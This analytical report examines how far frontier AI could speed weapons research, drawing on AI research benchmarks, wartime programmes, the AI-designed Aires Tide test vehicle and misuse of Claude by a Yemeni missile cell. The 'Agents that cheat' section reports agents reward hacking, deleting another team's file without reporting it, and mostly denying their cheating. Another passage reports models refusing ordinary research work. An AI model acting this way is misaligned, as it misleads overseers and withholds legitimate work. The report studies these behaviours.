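Mathematical results are often the easiest to check, and AI did extremely well in mathematics in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. So the Los Alamos team is right that easy checking helps, but making many attempts is not enough unless the attempts are fairly good.

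These results matter directly for code-breaking, which is largely mathematics. Most weapons research is more like laboratory science, where a researcher has to choose experiments, pay for them and learn from noisy results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best measurement of AI at this kind of work, although its eight tasks are all in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model.

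Jaffe and Sherburn separated research judgement from programming skill. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip and up to 120 hours in total. For comparison, 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford used the same coding model under the same limits, but had no AI help with designing experiments. At least two researchers attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best human result.

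The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123, most of it salary. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has risen more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

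This result is important for a state with scarce chips, because a programme that gets twice as much from each experiment has in effect doubled its test equipment. It is also some of the strongest evidence for the second premise, because the models did better than professionals. But weapons research differs from these tasks in several ways.

Each task had a clear score that a computer could usually calculate in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts were not tested without a score. Still, we would expect a drop if the verification-cost argument is right. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The experts with the strongest runs first measured how much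 results varied when nothing had changed, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The models didn't invent much. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. They also found none among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no such inventions either, so the result doesn't show that AI can only recombine what people already know. Good engineering is mostly recombination, and a state could get a better drone from it, but an entirely new way to find submarines would probably take more.

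TasteVal gave the models their problems, but researchers also have to choose which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Governments already employ people to decide which weapons problems matter, so they don't yet need models to have this skill. They would need it if they wanted hundreds of thousands of agents to find their own work, because no staff could write that many assignments.

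A weapons programme would also need models that don't refuse the work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, even though all eight were ordinary AI research. A state would have to get versions with different limits, which the Pentagon failed to get from Anthropic.

### Faster science outside AI

Generous and colleagues estimate how long three AI achievements in other sciences would have taken at the old rate of progress. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that pace, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, until the 2070s. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until about 2045. An AI system also predicted nearly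 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, and at that rate, finding as many would have taken about 160 years.

The protein result is the most convincing of the three, because independent judges compared the predictions with structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. The weather figure covers only one step of the work, so running a forecast 45,000 times faster doesn't make meteorology advance 45,000 times faster. A weapons designer who could run that many more simulations would still benefit.

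The materials figure is much weaker. It comes from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project published in 2023, and counts compounds that a computer model predicts are stable, most of which nobody has made. Two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials. The claim of 160 years' progress therefore compares predictions with substances that scientists had mostly studied in more detail. A military that wants better armour needs a material that manufacturers can produce in quantity, and the list doesn't show which of its 400,000 compounds to try.

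All three systems are also specialised models, trained on large collections of data that scientists had spent decades gathering. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures worked out in laboratories. Weapons scientists have plenty of data on some things, such as how aircraft appear on radar, and very little on others. A general agent might help by connecting fields whose experts never meet. Generous and colleagues cite research which found that important materials discoveries came, on average, more than 50 per cent more slowly when the scientists with the necessary ideas were several contacts apart. This is a good reason to expect frontier models to speed up science, although the research measured delays in human networks rather than any gain from AI.

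Pruet and colleagues report that researchers have made very few measurements of how frontier models affect the pace of science as a whole. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this goal with a warning from the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might slow science down. If a model makes good predictions from a wrong theory, researchers have less reason to look for the right one, and a field could be "stuck in an intellectual rut" while its predictions keep improving.

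This is a serious worry for science over decades but a smaller one for a weapons programme with two years to produce results. Engineers built useful steam engines before anyone had a correct theory of heat. The programme gets into trouble when it has to work outside the range of its data. A model trained on a coating's behaviour at ordinary speeds may predict very accurately at those speeds but fail badly at ten times the speed, and without a theory, nobody on the team will know in advance where the failures begin.

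### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking is when an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and filed no report.

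OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Gray Swan recorded rates of 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two of Google's newest models, and 62.8 per cent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. A few months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

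Even a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent is high for a programme that relies on attempts that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose again that an honest attempt has one chance in 100,000 of success, and that agents fake a success as often as GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in Gray Swan's test. A million attempts would produce about ten real solutions and 8,000 fakes. If exposing each fake takes $1,000 of an expert's time, the state would spend $8 million checking results that cost $300,000 to produce. At a rate of 18.6 per cent, there would be 186,000 fakes, and exposing them would cost $186 million. Gray Swan's scenarios aren't weapons problems, so the real rate could be quite different, but fakes will outnumber solutions unless cheating is rarer than success.

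The damage depends on how the agent's answers are checked. If an agent claims to have factored a large number, a computer can multiply the factors together and expose a false answer at once. If it claims that a missile design works because a simulation gave it a high score, the score may come from an error in the simulation. This can happen without any dishonesty by the agent, because a search through a million designs tends to find the few places where the simulation is wrong. The Los Alamos argument therefore depends on checks that are both easy to run and hard to pass with a wrong answer, and far fewer military problems have such a check than have a score a computer can calculate.

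Careful developers can reduce cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to leave few opportunities to cheat, had a model audit every run, and confirmed its findings by hand. The audit found no cheating in the final submissions of four current frontier models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This took a lot of work even with at most 48 runs per model, and a state with hundreds of thousands of agents would have to trust other agents with most of the auditing.

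### Weapons now or better AI first

Chips used for weapons research can't be used to improve AI at the same time. If models are improving quickly, a state may get its weapon sooner by letting them improve first. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by astronomers at the University of Arizona, makes a similar point. It calculates that if computer speeds double every 18 months, anyone facing a calculation that would take more than 26 months should wait and buy a faster machine.

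Suppose a weapons project needs *W* months of research if the state puts all its compute on it today and uses today's models throughout. Suppose also that if the compute stays on AI research instead, the amount of useful work the models can do doubles every *d* months. A state that waits *w* months and then moves all its compute to the project finishes the research after

*w* + *W*/2^(*w*/*d*)

months. Waiting helps only if *W* is more than about 1.44 times *d*.

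If the models' output doubles every year, a state should immediately start any project that current models could finish in less than about 17 months. For a 60-month project, it should wait about 21 months, until the models are nearly three and a half times as productive, and then finish in about 17 more, for a total of 39 months. If it instead splits its compute evenly from the start, so that AI improves at half speed and the weapons team adopts each new model as it arrives, the project takes about 52 months.

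Whether waiting helps depends on how fast AI improves. Jaffe and Sherburn give two different rates, and nobody knows whether either applies to weapons. If research output doubles every three months, as the models' efficiency with experiments does, any project that would take longer than about four months would finish sooner if it started later. If output doubles every 15 months, as the quality of the models' final results does, the threshold is about 21 months.

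The model understates how well a state would do by starting at once, because it assumes that AI stops improving when the weapons work begins. That would be roughly true only of a country that redirected nearly all its chips. If the American government took 5 per cent of the country's chips, AI companies would keep improving their models with the rest, and the weapons scientists could use each new model as it came out. They would gain little or nothing by waiting, provided the companies kept supplying them.

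A government could also take chips that were serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using compute equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that over the year it divided its compute about evenly between research and running models for users. Taking some of the chips that serve users would spare AI research, at least until the lost revenue delayed new data centres. But it would become more disruptive each year, because demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the capacity to produce them grows by a factor of 3.4.

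A deadline can matter more than these considerations. Leaders who expect a war within a year have no use for a weapon that arrives in month 39, so they should use their compute for shorter projects with the models they already have. They should also start early on anything that takes long to build and test, since better AI will do little to shorten those stages. If AI contributes less to weapons than its supporters expect, a state that waited for better models will also have lost time. Pruet and colleagues warn that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong path to an AI-enabled future, or in AI when other research would have served it better.

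## What earlier wartime research programmes achieved

No state has moved AI compute to weapons research on a large scale, so the best evidence on how quickly research becomes a weapon, and how much the resulting lead matters, comes from older programmes. The American government turned its scientists to the atomic bomb, radar, the hydrogen bomb and, in the 1980s, intelligent military machines. Historians remember these programmes because they were unusual, so we can't use them to estimate a new programme's odds of success. But they include two quick successes, a slow one and a failure, and the reasons for the differences are fairly clear.

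### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80 per cent of this went on the plants that made the bombs' uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 per cent, and other research and development received another 4 per cent. The whole project cost less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks during the war, according to figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

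At its peak in June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people, at most a couple of thousand of them at Los Alamos. Construction workers left quickly, with a fifth of those at the Hanford plutonium site leaving every month, so about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The first bombs were ready about three years after the army took over the work in 1942.

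J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein explains Germany's failure in the same way, arguing that German physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to turning it into an industrial programme.

If a machine had done all the research and design for free, the United States would have saved at most 8 per cent of what it spent on the atomic bomb. But research also determines which factories a government needs. Nobody knew in 1942 which method of producing uranium for bombs would work, so American officials built two huge plants that used different methods and a smaller one that used a third. The two huge plants took more than half of the budget. Better advice might have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, provided officials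 trusted it enough to give up the alternatives during a war.

The United States was the only nuclear power from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. The lead had its greatest effect in the first month, when American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and Japan surrendered within days. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August each contributed to the surrender. Japan was already losing and had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

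### The monopoly and the Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and river routes to the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. Stalin wanted to stop the three powers from creating a West German state. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* (Avey, 2019), a political scientist's study of the crisis, argues that he acted before he had his own atomic bomb because he thought his position in Germany would only get worse.

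The American arsenal was also small and hard to use. It held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those bombers needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 took almost two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare only two a day, so preparing all 50 bombs would have taken nearly a month. General Curtis LeMay took command of the bomber force late in 1948 and ordered a practice attack, in which no crew hit its target.

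The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster about ten against an attack in Europe. American planners thought Soviet troops could overrun the continent in about six months. They also believed that atomic bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union, and that the United States would also have to raise a large army.

Stalin learned from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, how few atomic bombs the United States had. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, describes a Soviet policy of refusing to look frightened while scientists hurried to end the American monopoly. The United States never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions.

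President Truman was reluctant to use the bomb. On 21 July 1948, four weeks into the blockade, his defence secretary asked him to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. Truman told the meeting that "this isn't a military weapon", and two days later he refused, as Wellerstein (2025) recounts in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. But in September he told military leaders that he would order the bomb's use if he had to.

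The monopoly probably made Stalin more careful. Soviet forces largely left the aircraft supplying Berlin alone and didn't jam their radar, although jamming could have crippled the airlift. Soviet officials continued to help run the air traffic centre that kept the flights safe. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade without having prevented the creation of a West German state. Avey attributes part of this restraint to fear of the bomb, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. They had other reasons to avoid a war, including the deaths of 26 or 27 million of their people in the last one.

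The US monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history therefore made the Soviet Union somewhat more cautious, but it didn't let the United States dictate terms. To do that, a government also needs enough of the weapons, a reliable way to deliver them and the will to use them, and in 1948 the United States was short of all three.

### What espionage was worth

The shortage of bombs did not last. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 170 American bombs in 1949, 438 in 1951 and 841 in 1952, so the date of the first Soviet test mattered a great deal. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies. Other estimates of the time that spying saved are lower, including one of six months to two years cited in History Today's *Catching Fuchs*.

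If the highest estimate is right, the US nuclear monopoly would have lasted about three years longer without espionage, and during those years the United States would have had hundreds of bombs instead of dozens. Washington might then have been able to demand much more. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet test and the Korean War were among the reasons the United States built so many bombs.

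Soviet espionage is also a natural experiment in the value of research. Fuchs gave Soviet scientists much of what a state might hope to get from automated researchers, including a detailed description of a working bomb, which they copied. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the programme still involved more than 600,000 people, most of whom looked for uranium, mined it or built plants. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had promised a bomb in 1947, but problems shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year. The Soviet Union needed four years from August 1945 to build the bomb, and on the estimates above, having the answers in advance shortened the work by between a tenth and two-fifths.

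The programmes' findings were of no use until someone in power believed them. By October 1941 the Soviet government had a secret British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. But German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The Soviet bomb programme stayed small until the bombing of Hiroshima showed that the report was right.

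According to The New York Review of Books, a Soviet physicist noticed in 1942 that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared from American journals and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. A government that took a large share of commercial AI chips would leave a similar clue, because customers worldwide would notice the shortage.

### Radar

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got its research into battle faster. It had the great advantage that British researchers had already made the crucial invention, the cavity magnetron, which made it possible to fit accurate radar into an aircraft. Britain lacked the time and resources to exploit it, so a secret mission took one to Washington in September 1940, and MIT set up the laboratory a month later, as MIT News recounts. By October 1942, American cruisers were using radar that grew out of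 this work in night battles off Guadalcanal.

According to its successor, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the laboratory employed 3,500 people and spent almost $4 million a month at its peak in 1945. It developed more than 100 radar systems, and industry produced $1.5 billion worth of equipment from its designs. Even if the laboratory had spent at its peak rate throughout, its research would have cost about a sixth as much as the production. But American companies already made radios in large numbers and could switch to radar, while the Manhattan Project had to build new kinds of factory.

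Radar was also easy to test. An engineer could point a new set at an aircraft and see at once whether it worked, and crews reported faults that the laboratory could correct in the next version. In terms of the Los Alamos argument about attempts that use few resources, testing took little effort and a faulty set was unlikely to pass.

German submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942, according to Google Arts & Culture. They sank nine in September and October 1943 combined, while aircraft with radar destroyed 25 submarines. Radar was only part of the reason. By 1943 the Allies also had more escort ships and long-range aircraft and were reading many German messages, and the comparison starts from one of the worst months of the war. On land, Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII* describes how the laboratory's radar aimed anti-aircraft guns at Germany's V-1 flying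 bombs.

In February 1943 German engineers recovered a magnetron from a British bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam, and by the end of the year German submarines carried detectors that warned them of the new Allied radar. But Germany never got many radars of this kind into service. The Allies therefore kept much of their lead until the war ended in 1945. That lead helped them win battles but did not bring a quick victory.

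### Computers and the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is the closest precedent for turning computing power to weapons. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of shells, but its first job was to work out whether the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", could work. The historian Anne Fitzpatrick describes in *Teller's Technical Nemeses* how ENIAC's tiny memory, about 1,000 bits, forced the scientists to leave out several physical effects. They ran the calculation in 1945 and 1946 and learned very little from it.

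Los Alamos then waited years for a better machine. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that 100 people would need four years to do the whole problem by hand. In January 1950, after the Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb that nobody knew how to build. Rough hand calculations soon suggested that the Super would fail. Early in 1951 Teller and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam found a different design, which was also easier to calculate. Scientists checked it on several new computers, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Nobody ran the full calculation for the original Super until the late 1960s.

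Fitzpatrick argues that a lack of computing power was one of the main causes of the hydrogen bomb's delay. This probably does explain the wasted years, since a better computer in 1946 could have shown Teller that his idea was failing and led him to look for another. But the computer would not have produced the new idea. Today's automated researchers can propose designs as well as test them, so ENIAC may be a poor guide to what they could do, although TasteVal found little real invention in their work.

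The Soviet Union caught up quickly. In August 1953, nine months after the American test, it exploded a less advanced kind of hydrogen bomb, and in November 1955 it tested one on the same principle as the American design. After the 1953 test, it was briefly ahead in deliverable bombs. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that an aircraft could drop the 1953 bomb, while the American device of 1952 weighed about 80 tons and was never meant as a weapon.

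Historians do not know how much spying helped the Soviet Union build a hydrogen bomb. Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super in April 1946, according to PBS's *Super Conference*. The physicist Hans Bethe argued that anything Fuchs passed on would have been irrelevant or misleading, because the Super didn't work, but Teller thought it could have been useful. Wellerstein and Geist suspect that Soviet scientists reached the 1955 design largely through their work on the 1953 bomb. In that case, a rival with good scientists closed most of the gap by itself. The lead gave the United States little advantage, because both countries already had atomic bombs and a more powerful bomb did not greatly change what either could safely demand.

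The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in September 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have used supercomputer simulations, along with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They can rely on the simulations because they can check them against decades of test results. Those results are much less useful for a radically new design, and the laboratories have mostly maintained older designs.

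### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme to create what it called a new generation of machine intelligence. It spent an extra $1 billion over ten years, according to the standard history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). The money went into chips, computer design and AI software, which DARPA hoped to advance together. According to a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, DARPA promised the Air Force an electronic assistant for its pilots, the Army self-driving vehicles, and the Navy software to help commanders run a battle.

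Vision was a particular problem for the robotic vehicle. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), when the work began, software that built a detailed picture from two cameras needed more computing power than a vehicle could carry, and range finders that needed less were too slow. In 1987 the vehicle crossed about 600 metres of rough country at three kilometres an hour, which was impressive research but no use to an army. Some of the programme's planning software proved useful, but none of the services got the intelligent machine that DARPA had set out to build. Driverless cars first finished a long desert race in 2005, 22 years after the programme began, using far better computers and sensors.

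*Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment published at the time in Communications of the ACM, called the plan ambitious and perhaps too tightly scheduled, but "basically sound". The schedule was partly political. Roland and Shiman write that Robert Kahn, the DARPA official who conceived the programme, wanted it to support his fellow computer scientists and developed a rationale that would win political backing. Military products helped justify the funding, but they also committed DARPA to inventions that nobody yet knew how to make.

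More money might have helped a little, since the programme's budget, adjusted for inflation, was well under a tenth of the Manhattan Project's. But even a much larger budget could not have bought computers in 1985 as powerful as those of 2005.

### Why some programmes worked quickly

| Programme | What existed at the start | Time to first use or test | Lead over the main rival | What the lead bought |
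|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The basic physics, but no factories | About 3 years | 4 years | Help in defeating Japan, then some Soviet caution |
| Radar | A working magnetron and a radio industry | About 2 years | Most of the war | Fewer ships lost and more accurate guns |
| Hydrogen bomb | A design that did not work | 11 years from the first idea, under 3 from Truman's order | 9 months to 3 years | Little |
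| Strategic Computing | Promising laboratory software | None of the main machines in 10 years | None | Nothing directly |

The speed of each programme depended mostly on how much its scientists still had to invent. Radar engineers had a working device on the first day. The Manhattan Project had physics good enough to justify building factories, and it had the resources to try several methods at once. Hydrogen bomb researchers spent years on a bad idea, then needed less than two years to test a good one. DARPA's vehicle depended on several new inventions and could not work until all of them did.

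A state that wanted results from redirected compute within two years would therefore do best with weapons whose principles its scientists already understand and whose parts its factories already make. Promising its generals a new way to find submarines by a certain date would be much riskier.

The comparison with automated research is weakest at the start of a programme. The Manhattan Project needed almost two years to reach its full workforce, and it had to recruit and house its workers and replace those who left. An AI company can start thousands of copies of a model in hours, and the copies can work on many weapons at once. DARPA's failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because DARPA was trying to invent capable AI, which a state in December 2026 already has.

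Keeping a lead may be harder now. The Soviet Union started its crash programme in a ruined country and without a secure supply of uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in East Germany the following year. China can't end a shortage of advanced chips by prospecting, but it has strong AI models, plenty of engineers and a working economy, so American officials should be careful about assuming that a shortage will hold it back for long.

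The wartime budgets are also a poor guide to cyber weapons. These need no factories, so faster research could speed up nearly all the work of making them.

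## Evidence that AI speeds the design of physical weapons

By December 2026 there was some direct evidence of how much AI speeds up the design of physical weapons such as missiles, drones and warheads. The cases differ mainly in how far each weapon got. A weapon is *announced* if there is only a claim, a plan or a design, *tested* if someone has tried out the hardware, and *fielded* if forces can use it. None of the best-documented cases has yet produced a fielded weapon.

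### What AI did on Aires Tide

The strongest case is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that American nuclear weapons laboratories designed with a commercial frontier model. It has flown, and several of the people and laboratories involved have publicly described the work.

An engineer designing such a vehicle normally draws one version, simulates how it heats and shakes in flight, studies the results and changes the drawing. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia National Laboratories, explains in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected AI to the simulation programs so that the AI could do these steps itself. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without overheating it. The AI would then run simulations, compare the results and offer several options.

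According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, AI tools designed the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including the positions of the sensors and power connections. They also helped researchers improve its resistance to heat and stress. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* reports that the laboratory used AI to optimise the payload and also contributed modelling and simulation. Its El Capitan supercomputer modelled heat and vibration.

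People decided what the vehicle was for, connected the programs, and printed, assembled and tested the parts. In Turner's account, they also chose among the AI's options. A conference biography, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Siva Rajamanickam PhD*, credits "closed-loop agentic systems", which suggests that AI agents used each result to pick the next design without waiting for a person. Both descriptions could be true if the agents searched for designs and the engineers approved what they found. None of these accounts gives the number of designs the AI tried or the share engineers rejected, so it is hard to tell how much of the judgement came from the model.

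The model was also fairly old. SIGNAL Media calls it "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3, which Los Alamos had already installed on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so better commercial models were available by the time Aires Tide flew. A team starting today could probably give the AI more of the work.

Williams, who heads the nuclear weapons agency NNSA, writes that the model's licence came with safeguards configured for national security work. The laboratories therefore got an adapted model by agreement, without the kind of threats the Pentagon made against Anthropic.

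### How much time and money it saved

NNSA compares Aires Tide with "traditional manufacturing" but doesn't define the term. Sandia says the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. By Sandia's figures, the project was about five times faster than normal. NNSA's figure of seven would be right only if the work normally took 35 months.

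The drop test Sandia describes came later, on 19 May. If the usual two years includes a flight, it should be compared with the about seven and a half months from October to the drop, which would make the project only about three times faster. That would still be a large saving of time for a government laboratory.

The claimed cost saving may have little to do with AI design. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the laboratories were "producing these vehicles in weeks" at a fifteenth of the usual cost, which sounds like the cost of making each vehicle. If so, much of the saving probably came from the printer. The team printed the 11-foot fuselage in less than six days by nesting its seven pieces inside one another and printing them all at once. Turner says the laboratories have data for a comparison with older methods, but neither NNSA's announcement nor Sandia's gives a cost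 in dollars.

The laboratories could have measured what AI added by giving a second team the same printer and deadline but no AI. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much the AI, the printing, the supercomputers and the attention managers give a flagship project each contributed. Work on Aires Tide evidently began without help from the Genesis Mission, the programme NNSA credits for it, because President Trump created that programme the following month. Turner said one of the main difficulties was exchanging design files between laboratories at different sites, which a better model would not necessarily have made easier.

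### Why a test vehicle is not a warhead

The test vehicles were smaller than the one NNSA displayed in Washington. Sandia describes a half-scale version released from a balloon, and SIGNAL Media reports that the team dropped two small vehicles this way and recovered one. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet reaches only about 440 metres a second, while an intercontinental missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000. The drops could show that the vehicle fell steadily and that its sensors worked, but they revealed little about whether the AI's design could survive the heat of re-entry.

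A warhead must also do much more than a test vehicle. Its nuclear explosive must go off when ordered, must never go off by accident and should still work after decades in storage. If a test vehicle breaks up, engineers can learn from the failure and print another. Unless the United States resumed nuclear testing, a radically new warhead could not have a test as direct as Aires Tide's. It would therefore be extremely difficult to verify, whereas a test vehicle is easy to verify.

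Aires Tide has been tested, but only as a half-size measuring instrument. Sandia describes it as a concept demonstrator that was "not for production". Designing an American warhead with a frontier model is so far only an ambition.

The weapons laboratories also use AI for more routine work. Livermore researchers have built a camera system that checks 3D-printed parts layer by layer, and they have demonstrated it on a component too large for an ordinary CT scan. Another Livermore team uses AI agents to install, run and repair programs on supercomputers, with people checking important decisions. These tools may matter more to a warhead programme than a new way to shape a fuselage, because staff have to inspect parts and run simulations throughout the programme. Livermore has demonstrated that AI can support weapons development in these ways, but this work has not produced a new weapon.

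### The case for quickly made nuclear weapons

Williams wants AI not only to save money on test flights but also to help the United States devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those it already plans, soon enough to influence its adversaries' decisions. He thinks a rival has less reason to introduce a novel nuclear weapon if the United States can quickly field a response. In a speech that a Livermore research centre published in May 2026, Williams (2026) said that NNSA would now define itself mainly by producing weapons rather than by maintaining existing ones.

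He also thinks the government's usual process is too slow for this. In GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, he called government spending on AI "a rounding error" compared with industry's and said NNSA can no longer take five to seven years to buy technology. FedScoop (2026) reports that at the same event he described his job as running "the dark side" of the Genesis Mission.

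NNSA has begun to reorganise around this goal. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities* describes a team, set up in 2025, that aims to field new nuclear weapons in three to five years instead of ten. NNSA's target for real weapons, a two- to threefold speedup, is therefore much more modest than its claim for Aires Tide. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that NNSA also plans a single programme to design, prototype and demonstrate advanced systems. The government has asked for $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons activities, about 13 per cent more than Congress provided for 2026.

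One objection is that other countries will respond by building more weapons. Williams replies that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, not an arms race. The distinction has some merit, since a laboratory that can design a weapon quickly doesn't have to build thousands of them. Supporters of a more responsive weapons complex have long argued that it could allow a smaller arsenal, because a country would need fewer spare warheads as insurance. But Williams is asking for new kinds of weapons as well as the ability to design them, and Russia has no way to check that the United States will stop at developing that ability.

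Recent history also gives some reason to doubt that a technical lead discourages rivals from developing new kinds of weapons. In 2018 President Putin unveiled several unusual nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as an answer to American missile defences. Russia might have built them even without those defences, but the American lead didn't deter it. Williams's argument would be stronger if he showed that rivals had dropped a project because they expected a quick American response.

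Other critics, Spaulding and Asplund (2026), argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA's push to make warhead cores faster cuts corners on safety and risks nuclear instability. They are criticizing production, not AI, but faster design would add to the pressure on the same factories.

### The missile cell in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to write missile software, according to Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The group had three projects: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a job, such as writing code or reviewing what another copy had written.

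The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Its safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, and it eventually banned their accounts. By then the cell had built its own simulation tools, which run without Claude.

Anthropic could see only part of the wider programme and does not name the organisation behind it. The Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, has fired missiles at Israel, about 2,000 kilometres away, since 2023. United Nations investigators have traced much of its missile technology to Iran. If the cell worked for the Houthis, it may have been trying to make them less reliant on foreign help for what they could already do.

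Anthropic found three other groups using Claude to develop software for weapons.

| Group | What it used Claude for | How far the work is known to have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for missiles | One rocket test, which apparently failed |
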